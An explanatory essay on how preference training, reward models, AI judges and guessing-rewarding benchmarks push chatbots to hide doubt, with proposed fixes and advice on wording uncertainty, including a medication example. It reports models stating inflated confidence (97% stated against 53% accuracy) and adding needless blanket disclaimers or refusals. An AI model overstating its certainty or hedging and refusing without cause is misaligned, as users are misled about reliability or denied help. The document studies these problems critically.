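Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between answers, so a dislike of hedges can change how a model writes for everyone. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, then adjust the chatbot so its answers score higher.

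### How a small bias grows

A standard formula links the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores imply that raters choose each answer half the time, and a one-point lead for answer A implies that they choose it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

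Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that differ only by a hedge, and they choose the answer without the hedge 55% of the time. The best-fitting score for that answer is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points.

Next, developers adjust the chatbot to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best compromise is

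new odds of hedging = old odds × e^(−0.20/β) = old odds × (0.45/0.55)^(1/β)

With β at 1, a model that hedged half its answers before training would hedge 45% of them afterward, which matches the raters' choices. But developers often use much smaller values, and at 0.1 the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power. The table shows how often the model would hedge after training.

| β | If raters choose the plain answer 52% of the time | If they choose it 55% of the time |
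|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 2% |

In the bottom right cell, the model almost stops hedging, even though 45% of the raters' choices favoured the hedge. Real training may stop earlier, but it also pushes the model to hedge less.

The result doesn't depend on why raters prefer the plain answer. The same 55% would appear in the data whether the cause was the certainty effect, the confidence heuristic, a reluctance to check, or a dislike of vague odds that grows stronger when raters compare answers side by side.

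The example assumes the answers are otherwise identical. If being correct were worth two points, a hedged correct answer would still score 1.8 points higher than an unhedged wrong one. The bias matters most after the model has chosen an answer and only its stated confidence can change, which is the stage that determines calibration.

### Raters and reward models

Zhou and colleagues looked for expressions of doubt and certainty in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. In direct comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text. Text that expressed certainty also lost to plain text, by a similar margin. The raters' choices therefore show a bias against expressed doubt but no sign of a preference for expressed certainty.

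The reward model had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it only the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain openings and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain opening 99.7% of the time. This figure is rough because openings without answers are unusual inputs, but it suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a bias before the chatbot's own training begins.

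Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias in how reward models treat confidence scores. They attached random scores to good and bad answers. When one copy of an answer had a score of 7 to 10 and an otherwise identical copy had a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was bad. Leng and colleagues also found that chatbots stated a wide range of confidence levels before preference training but mostly stated levels near the top afterward.

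The problem persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on RewardBench 2, a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

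Fein and colleagues argue that an unbiased reward model with some knowledge of the subject should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. How often a chatbot should hedge also depends on the gaps between the scores, so developers have to choose those as well as the order. If hedging loses one point on a right answer and gains one on a wrong answer, a chatbot scores higher on average by hedging when it is less than 50% sure. If hedging gains three points on a wrong answer, that threshold rises to 75%.

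Votes by chatbot users show a weaker version of the same pattern. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for one. They measured how strongly votes went with various traits, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Trait of the answer | Link with winning votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
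| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |

These numbers depend on both how often the two answers differ on a trait and how well the difference predicts the vote. If one answer were more confident in every pair, 0.10 would mean that the more confident answer won 55% of the time. If the answers differed in admitted uncertainty in only one pair in five, −0.05 would mean that the answer that admitted more won 37.5% of those pairs. A small number can therefore reflect a fairly strong dislike of a trait if the answers rarely differ on it.

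Confident answers may also be better, so the votes don't show that confidence itself attracts people. Findeis and colleagues used an AI model to label the traits, and it may have labelled some answers as more correct because they sounded confident.

### AI judges and the meaning of "likely"

Developers also use language models as judges, to compare answers in training and to grade tests. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five such judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers when they were plain, 90.1% when they expressed certainty and 47.8% when they included a hedge. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the figures were 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%.

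Human judges in the same work based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct, and hedges didn't sway them. People can recognise a hedged answer as correct and still like it less, so this finding is consistent with the bias in preference data. The AI judges tested are now old models, and the larger ones were less sensitive to hedges, so current AI judges may be much less affected by them.

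Clear instructions could also help. The honesty rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 out of 5 to a confident answer that is entirely wrong and 3 to "I don't know". If a confident right answer gets 5, a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 50% sure. An unconfident wrong answer gets 2, so hedging a wrong answer raises its score by one point, half as much as abstaining would.

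A judge also has to interpret the hedge. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between a percentage chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words. They varied the percentage to find the point at which a model chose the two options equally often. The table compares some of these points with typical human interpretations from earlier research.

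| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 83% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Likely | 80% | 5% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | 5% | 55% | 4% | 4% |

The models ranked the phrases in broadly the same order but assigned them different values. As a judge, one of these models might treat "likely" as a mild hedge or as an admission that the answer is probably wrong.

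The method may underestimate the probabilities that models assign to the words. A model that interprets "likely" as 80% but avoids vague odds would still choose a stated 60% chance over a "likely" one. The switching points therefore measure how a model acts on a word, which may differ from how it interprets the word.

Wang and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the models' choices between gambles with stated odds. The fit was poor for some models, and estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.01 to 4.00, compared with 2.63 in a human study. Replacing the odds with words changed many of the estimates. So if an AI judge gives hedged answers lower scores, developers shouldn't assume it has learned the human certainty effect.

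### Tests that reward guessing

Models could learn to hide their doubts even if raters had no bias. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

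"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' factual errors to pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but its test scores would then fall.

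Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) For a model that is 60% sure, the expected score from answering is

0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60

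A model that is 60% sure should abstain. At 80% sure, its expected score is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so it should answer. With a target of 50%, an error loses only 1 point, so the model should answer even when it is 60% sure.

The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 30, one abstains and the other guesses, getting six right. Under ordinary scoring, the model that guesses leads by 76 to 70. With a 75% target, it loses 72 points for its 24 errors and trails by 4 to 70.

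The best policy depends on the target. Stating the target lets one model follow the best policy for each, so developers don't have to guess how cautious the model should be, as they do when the penalty is hidden.

Models may not follow a stated target exactly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, with no stated target, the open model Gemma 27B abstained only when its confidence was below about 39%. That would be the best policy if each error carried a penalty of about 0.63 points. When the instructions set a target, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the target.

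Fixing either the tests or the raters' bias would not fix the other. A developer who wants more honest expressions of doubt has to address both, as well as any published rules for how the model should behave.

### Whether users would leave

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, made a commercial case against confidence targets in a 2025 essay for The Conversation. In Live Science's version, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Xing accepts that suitable targets would reduce errors but warns about the effect on users. According to the summary in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, people could quickly become frustrated and leave even if ChatGPT said "I don't know" only 30% of the time. In Stuff's version, Xing adds that computing costs favour fast, overconfident answers and that business incentives work against reducing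 errors.

Some evidence supports Xing. Nahar and colleagues found that abstention lowered users' satisfaction, and Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges lowered people's desire to use the AI. Abstention also withholds correct answers, about half of them in a simulation by Yona and colleagues.

None of this shows that users would leave a chatbot that abstains more, and nobody appears to have published data on whether they do. The Chatbot Arena votes are closer to ordinary use, and refusals lose support there. The link between votes and factual correctness is about twice as strong, though voters only choose between two answers and don't decide whether to keep a subscription. Users' first reactions may also fade, as the gig drivers' did.

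Xing's figure of 30% also depends on how a company uses the proposal. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a target, but a company needn't use the same target in its product. A chatbot that can follow any target could give its best guess about a film and abstain on a drug dose. It could also hedge, omit details or ask a clarifying question, which Kalai and colleagues mention as alternatives to "I don't know".

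Xing is therefore probably right that frequent abstention would annoy people, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would drive them away, and there is even less evidence about occasional hedges. A company could find out by varying the target for random groups of users and comparing how many return after several months.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in training itself. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing for the same reason as the tests do. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence, q, along with its answer, and used the reward

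reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. The table gives the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
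| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest figure earns the most. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model doesn't benefit from choosing a bad answer just because that answer is certain to be wrong.

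Some other scoring rules don't have this second property. The logarithmic score, for example, also rewards honest confidence, but its penalty for confident errors has no limit. If training used that penalty, an honest answer at 60% confidence would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. The model would therefore score better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong.

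Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The expected calibration error on such questions was 37 percentage points with the ordinary reward and 3 with the new one. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% with the ordinary reward to 62.1% with the new one, and discrimination rose from chance (0.50) to 0.69.

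The gains were smaller on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where calibration error averaged 21 points, compared with 46 under the ordinary reward and 40 before either kind of training. That is a large improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on average can still mislead people badly.

For mathematics, they also tried a short warm-up on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell significantly, possibly because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier.

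The method weakens Xing's point about computing requirements, because the model gives its answer and confidence in one response. Adding a separate model to estimate confidence reduced the error to 7 points on the original task, but required training and running two large models.

A more serious limitation is that the reward requires a known right answer, so developers can use it for mathematics and factual questions but not for most requests for advice. If they later train the same model on raters' choices, a reward model that gives higher scores to confident answers could undo some of the improvement.

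### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues tried to remove that bias without using an answer key. Their first method retrains the reward model:

1. Take pairs of answers in which raters chose one and rejected the other.
2. Make two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score.
3. Train the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one.
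4. Use the retrained reward model to train the chatbot.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what is left and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

A stated confidence of 90% adds 0.8 points to the score of an answer that is one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from the score of an answer that is one point below.

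When Llama3-8B answered common-sense questions directly, its calibration error was 17 points after ordinary preference training, 12 with the first method and 5 with the second. Both methods also raised accuracy slightly. But discrimination hardly changed, falling from 0.58 to 0.56 with the first method and staying at 0.58 with the second. On this test, the model mostly learned to state less confidence overall, and its confidence was no better a guide to which answers to check. Scores on a test of difficult technical requests fell a little, from 14.6 to 14.1 with the first method and 13.7 with the second.

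Both methods substitute popularity for accuracy. Raters may reject a correct answer because it is badly organised, and the reward model would then learn that the answer deserves low confidence.

Fein and colleagues' 2026 method edits the reward model's internal activations instead. They first collect pairs of identical answers with and without a hedge. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gives a direction that represents hedging. Before the reward model computes a score, they subtract the part of its activation that lies along this direction:

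new activation = old activation − α × (amount along the direction) × direction

With α at 1, this correction removes the hedging signal completely. It reduced the bias in all five reward models. Afterwards, the models scored plain answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged answers higher on the other questions. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

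The same technique was less reliable when answers had a label of low, medium or high confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether the answer it chose was right. The edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. For the model that had started with the highest correlation, it lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, though a half-strength edit left it intact. The edit can evidently remove useful information along with the bias, so developers would have to tune it for each reward model.

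Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores. A chatbot trained this way might hedge more, but not in the right places, and misplaced hedges can make people less likely to accept correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging only on wrong turns cut people's acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%. But when the AI relied on its own estimate of uncertainty, it mistakenly hedged on 13 correct turns, and acceptance of those turns was 49%, compared with 87% without hedges.

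### Changing the raters' task

Developers can also collect more reliable choices from raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that a forced choice can record a preference the rater doesn't have. It recommends letting raters say they are unsure, without penalty. If the 55% in the earlier example came mostly from hurried raters with no real preference, giving them that option would shrink the bias before training could amplify it.

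Asking raters more specific questions may also help. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to bring its wording closer to its internal confidence. Human raters compared versions of the model on four separate qualities: whether the expressions of doubt varied, sounded natural, suited the context and helped the user decide how far to rely on the answer. A rater might find a hedge clumsy but useful, and a single overall vote would not record both judgments.

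A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is right can't tell whether its hedge is helpful. Developers could show raters the right answer before they choose. Raters could then reward a hedge on a wrong answer and mark down an unnecessary hedge. This would take more work, because someone has to find the right answer first, and it would work only for questions that have a right answer.

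## Choosing how a model says it is unsure

A model can estimate its own accuracy well and still express that estimate badly. Designers have to decide when the model should mention doubt, which part of the answer the doubt applies to, and what form it should take.

### Whether to mention doubt at all

OpenAI addresses many of these decisions in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should)" influence what the user does. Expressing it matters more when the model is less sure and when a mistake would do the user more harm. The model should first try to resolve the uncertainty, for example by looking up a current estimate of Paraguay's population instead of relying on an old census.

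OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

As with the similar ranking by Fein and colleagues, when to hedge depends on the gaps between the outcomes. Suppose they score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average scores are

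Plain answer: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

Hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

No answer: 0

A plain answer scores highest when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and declining to answer scores highest below that. Hedging is never the best choice under this scoring. It would become worthwhile only if a confident error counted as much worse than a hedged one.

Questions about medicines often meet this condition. Suppose a confident error about a medicine scores −20. The score for a hedged error depends on how the user responds to the hedge. In the puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people accepted wrong moves about two-fifths less often when the moves were hedged. If the same holds here, about three-fifths of the harm remains, and a hedged error scores about −12. If the answer also names a check that catches nine errors in ten, a tenth of the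 harm remains, and a hedged error scores −2.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedge alone | Hedge and a check | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 70% | −4.60 | −2.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 40% | −11.20 | −6.80 | −0.80 | 0 |

With these scores, the plain answer is best when confidence is above about 95%, the hedge with a check is best between 67% and 95%, and no answer is best below 67%. The hedge alone is never best. The scores are invented, but they show why "I'm not sure" does little to help with a high-stakes question unless it leads the user to a way to find the answer.

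The table assumes that the nuisance of checking halves the value of a right answer, from 2 points to 1. If the check takes a few seconds and lowers that value by only 0.2 points, the average score at 95% is 1.61, well above the plain answer's 0.90. When a mistake could be serious, the model should therefore suggest a quick check even if it is fairly sure.

### Marking the whole answer or the doubtful claim

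A hedge at the start or end of an answer is the simplest option, but it gives one confidence level for the whole answer, which can't describe several claims at once. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Labeling the answer "60% sure" would make each claim look doubtful, and labeling it "95% sure" would make the whole answer look more reliable than it is.

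A general warning also gives the user no reason to choose one suggestion over another. The experiments on pseudocertainty showed that people tend to ignore a risk that all their options share. With a hedge attached to one claim, users can see which claim to check. When a large part of an answer was uncertain, OpenAI's 2025 guidance allowed the hedge to go next to the relevant part or at the end.

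Highlighting the claims a model is unsure of can backfire, since unmarked text may look safe by comparison. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, highlighting raised agreement with the model without improving accuracy.

Developers should also estimate confidence in each factual claim and highlight claims rather than individual words. A model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, such as "big" and "large", even when its confidence in the fact is high. It may also give a false date a high probability.

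Users can also catch errors when a model states exactly what it has done, even if it expresses no doubt. In the puzzle experiment, participants read recorded exchanges in which another person told an AI which pieces to place on a board. Without seeing the board, they said how they would respond to the AI's messages. The table compares three versions of those messages.

| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
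|---|---|---|
| Original, often vague | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |

The description alone accounted for half of the reduction in accepted errors, with almost no drop in accepted right moves. The original messages sometimes repeated the instructor's vague description, such as "the pink piece", which hid any misunderstanding. A chatbot can do the same by writing "your tablets" when it could name the medicine.

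### Number, word or range

OpenAI's 2025 guidance favoured ordinary words over percentages by default. Its examples included "I'm not sure" for a model with no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" for one whose best guess could easily be wrong. Words read naturally and don't suggest more precision than the model has.

However, people and models differ widely in the percentages they attach to words such as "possible" and "likely". The intended percentage can therefore shift twice, once when the model puts it into words and again when the user interprets them.

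A percentage avoids most of this ambiguity, but the developer has to decide where to get it. In the puzzle task, the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to its chosen pieces averaged 97%, although it placed only 53% of pieces correctly. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, its average confidence for the same moves was 55%, close to its actual accuracy. Even these separate estimates were a weak guide to which moves were wrong, with a discrimination of 0.65.

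If a developer has a percentage that matches the model's accuracy, the model should report it unchanged. Raising it to offset people's decision weights, as in the correction by Nizri and colleagues, would mislead anyone who took it at face value. The model can also give a word and a number together, as in "probably, about 70%". The number makes the word precise, and the word helps readers who find percentages hard to use.

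People may also respond differently to "70% likely to be right" than to "30% likely to be wrong", because the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. Since describing an outcome as a gain or a loss can change people's choices, an answer to a serious question could give both figures, such as "right about seven times in ten and wrong about three".

When a model is unsure of a quantity, a range is a good way to show it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how many large animal species died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100–150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is not, because it implies knowledge that the model doesn't have.

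A range is incomplete without the chance that it contains the true value, because a model can give a range of any width. Yet readers may give this chance little attention, since Gaertig and Simmons found 75% and 95% intervals equally persuasive. Ranges can also lose some appeal among people who value the chance of an exactly right answer. But a user planning a budget or a journey can prepare for both ends of a range, which is harder with "probably $400".

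### First person or impersonal

"I'm not sure" means that the model has doubts, while "it is unclear" means that the matter itself is unsettled. The model should use whichever phrase is accurate. OpenAI's 2025 guidance distinguished several causes of doubt, including gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, an ambiguous request and questions that nobody can answer with certainty.

If a model has forgotten a drug's standard dose, "the dose is uncertain" is misleading, because a pharmacist could look it up. If doctors disagree about which of two treatments is better, "I'm not sure which is better" wrongly suggests that a more knowledgeable source would have a firm answer.

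Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI more than impersonal ones did, but also made people less keen to use it. A developer might therefore be tempted to choose impersonal hedges, which would keep users happier by attributing the uncertainty to the topic instead of the model's limits.

### Giving a reason, naming a check, asking or declining

A model that gives a reason for its doubt helps the user resolve it. A user who reads "If my information is up to date", one of OpenAI's suggested phrases, can check a recent source, and one who reads "If I understand what you mean" can clarify the request. "I may be wrong" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help the user decide what to check.

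A check has to be something the user can do that would reveal the error. "Consult a professional" is a poor check for someone with a headache at midnight, while "Read the name on the box" takes seconds and settles one question.

Clarifying questions help when the model is unsure what the user wants. OpenAI weighed the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model can assume Rochester, New York, say so and answer, because a wrong guess wastes only a moment. It should ask first before an action that can't be undone, such as sending money.

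The models in the puzzle study rarely asked for clarification. When they had to interpret images of the board, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often when the recorded AI partner had picked a wrong piece (22% of turns) as when the partner had picked the right one (11%).

But asking clarifying questions can also make users less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with help from an AI assistant. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got it straight away. Everyone completed three tasks, and in two of them the recommendation broke a requirement in the written brief.

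People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time reviewing its answers, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones.

Participants accepted errors more often on subjects the assistant's questions had covered than in parts of the answer no question had touched. In the smart lock task, for example, the brief required installation within a week. The assistant could ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock or have someone else do it, and its recommendation could then fit that choice but miss the deadline.

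Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers did fit the preferences people had just given. But that doesn't explain why they also accepted answers that broke requirements. By their own account, these people weren't unusually careless, since 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

A pilot study suggests that factual mistakes are even harder to spot than broken requirements. Each of 21 people saw one answer that broke a requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the contradiction.

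A clarifying question should not replace a statement of doubt about the answer. After asking, the assistant could list each requirement beside the part of the answer that meets it, such as "installation on Thursday, within your one-week limit". The user could then check each item against the brief, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

Declining makes sense when the model has no useful guess and can't get one by searching or asking. OpenAI gives the example of a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. A model that hasn't memorised the hash should recommend a tool that can calculate it. Saying "I believe it's" before a wrong hash is still a failure, because the hedge doesn't make the guess more useful. A model that declines should still give whatever help it can, because declining already lowers user satisfaction and a bare refusal leaves the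 user with no next step.

### A medication question at three levels of confidence

Suppose a user takes tablets for high blood pressure, sends a photo of the box and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The box is labelled lisinopril. People on lisinopril should generally avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees, because it can make lisinopril less effective and the combination can harm the kidneys. The model is reliable on this interaction, so the only uncertainty is whether it has read the label correctly. Its confidence in that reading is 95% with a clear photo, 70% with some glare and 40% with a badly blurred one.

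| Confidence | Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | "I'm an AI and could be wrong, but ibuprofen might not suit everyone with high blood pressure. Please consult a professional." | "Your box says lisinopril. Don't take ibuprofen with it unless your doctor or pharmacist has agreed, because it can make lisinopril less effective and harm your kidneys. Paracetamol is usually a better choice for a headache." |
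| 70% | "This is clearly lisinopril (70% confidence), so avoid ibuprofen." | "The name looks like lisinopril, but glare covers part of it. Could you check the box? If it is lisinopril, don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor or pharmacist has agreed." |
| 40% | "It might be lisinopril, so you should probably avoid ibuprofen." | "I can't read the name on the label. What does it say? Some blood pressure medicines don't mix well with ibuprofen, so please don't take any until you've checked." |

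At 95% confidence, the poor answer hedges the medical advice, which the model knows, and leaves out the name of the medicine, the only thing it could have misread. The better answer doesn't hedge, but it names the medicine, so a user who takes a different one has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

The poor answer's 70% figure contradicts the word "clearly", so users have to guess which to believe. The better answer limits the doubt to the name, explains it and suggests a check that takes seconds. It also keeps the medical advice firm, provided the name is right. A percentage would add little because the user can check the name on the box.

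At 40%, the model's best guess is more likely to be wrong than right. The poor answer happens to give cautious advice, but guessing would be dangerous if the model mistook the medicine for one that is safe with ibuprofen. The better answer asks for the name and adds the one piece of advice that doesn't depend on it. "I can't answer that" would be safer than a guess but much less helpful. In a similar example, where a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, OpenAI rejected both guessing and refusing, and preferred asking for the medicine's name.

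A model's stated confidence of 95% may be too high when names resemble each other. In the puzzle study, adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50%. The models tended to switch to a lookalike, but their stated uncertainty barely changed. Medicines with similar names could cause the same problem, which is another reason to name the medicine even when the model seems sure.

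### Signs that the wording is failing

The easiest failure to spot is a disclaimer that appears on every answer. If "I may make mistakes" accompanies both a simple sum and a drug dose, the user learns nothing about how reliable either answer is. In OpenAI's 2025 examples, needless doubt is also a fault. A model that can recall a widely published hash shouldn't introduce it with "If I remember correctly". If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should separate what has been reported from speculation rather than call everything hard to know.

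Hedges unrelated to accuracy are harder to spot because each one can look sensible. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, get 880 right and hedge 200 answers.

| | Plain answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% of 800 | 60% of 200 |
| Model B | 88% of 800 | 88% of 200 |

Model A hedges on the answers most worth checking. Checking the answers that Model B hedges on takes users time and finds errors no more often than checking answers at random. A developer couldn't tell the models apart by their overall accuracy, their rate of hedging or a few well-written examples, and would have to compare the accuracy of each model's plain answers with that of its hedged ones.

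The puzzle study shows how easily a model can end up like Model B. If each of the three models had hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median, it would have hedged 57% to 68% of its wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of its right ones. On the turns used in the experiment with people, GPT-4.1's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones, which helps explain why hedges based on it worked so poorly there.

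Even when a model gives an accurate low probability, confident wording around it can mislead readers. One way to test for this is to remove the number, show people the rest of the answer and ask how likely it is to be right. If the model's figure was 40% and readers say 90%, the wording conveys far more confidence than the number does. A long explanation may widen this gap.

### Adapting doubt to the user

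Users differ in whether they want every caveat or only the answer, and OpenAI's October 2026 update to the Model Spec leaves more room for such preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. But the model must still be truthful about its uncertainty, and shouldn't slant an answer towards what the user seems to want to hear.

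This suggests that a model can change how it expresses doubt to suit the user, but not how much doubt it conveys. For someone who dislikes hedging, "I could be mistaken, but I believe it may be lisinopril" can become "Probably lisinopril. Check the box," which is blunter but conveys the same doubt.

How unsure a model should be before it mentions doubt can reasonably depend on the user's situation. A nurse with the patient's records open can check a dose more easily than a relative can, and someone settling a bet about a film may want only a best guess. These differences are legitimate reasons to hedge more or less because they affect how much harm an error would do and how hard the answer is to check, whereas a user's dislike of hedges affects neither.

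Hiding a model's doubt from people who dislike it could do the most harm to those who most need to see it. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a strong desire for definite answers were worse at telling an AI's correct answers from its false ones. If a model learned from their reactions to stop hedging, they would lose warnings that could help them spot the false ones. The words "or should" in OpenAI's 2025 rule cover a user who would rather ignore the doubt but has good reason to act on it.

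Models may also misjudge what a user wants. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under OpenAI's updated Model Spec, models should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference and should distinguish what users have said from what the model has inferred. For example, someone who writes "just give me the answer" during a quiz has not asked for plain answers about medicines.

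Current memory systems have trouble with this distinction. Li and colleagues tested personal agents, AI assistants that act for one person over a long period, with four simulated users across 99 sessions each. The users' preferences covered things like how much explanation they wanted and when the agent should ask before acting. In 18 of 56 cases, a user's preference at work differed from their preference in private life.

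Agents that searched past conversations for relevant passages did no better than agents with no memory. Agents that kept notes in files chose correctly more often, but they also applied preferences in the wrong setting. Even when given the right preference, agents often reverted to their default behavior. The users were simulations based on television characters, so the exact results may not carry over to real people. The results still suggest that it is risky to let an agent infer from old conversations that someone doesn't want to be told when it is unsure.

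A safer design lets users choose how the model expresses doubt, tells them what the choice changes, and keeps a minimum level of warning for serious risks. The setting could offer "brief" and "detailed" doubt, but no "none" option for questions about medicines.

### The developers' published rules

The 2025 Model Spec classed its advice on expressing uncertainty as a guideline. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that guidelines are weak defaults, which context can override without an explicit request from the user. Only an explicit request can override principles at the next level up. That stronger level seems more suitable for expressing doubt about serious risks, because otherwise a user's impatient tone might be enough to remove a warning.

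OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. This fits the decision to drop most style rules. The 2025 phrases are therefore best read as examples of what OpenAI wanted, not as a list its current models must follow.

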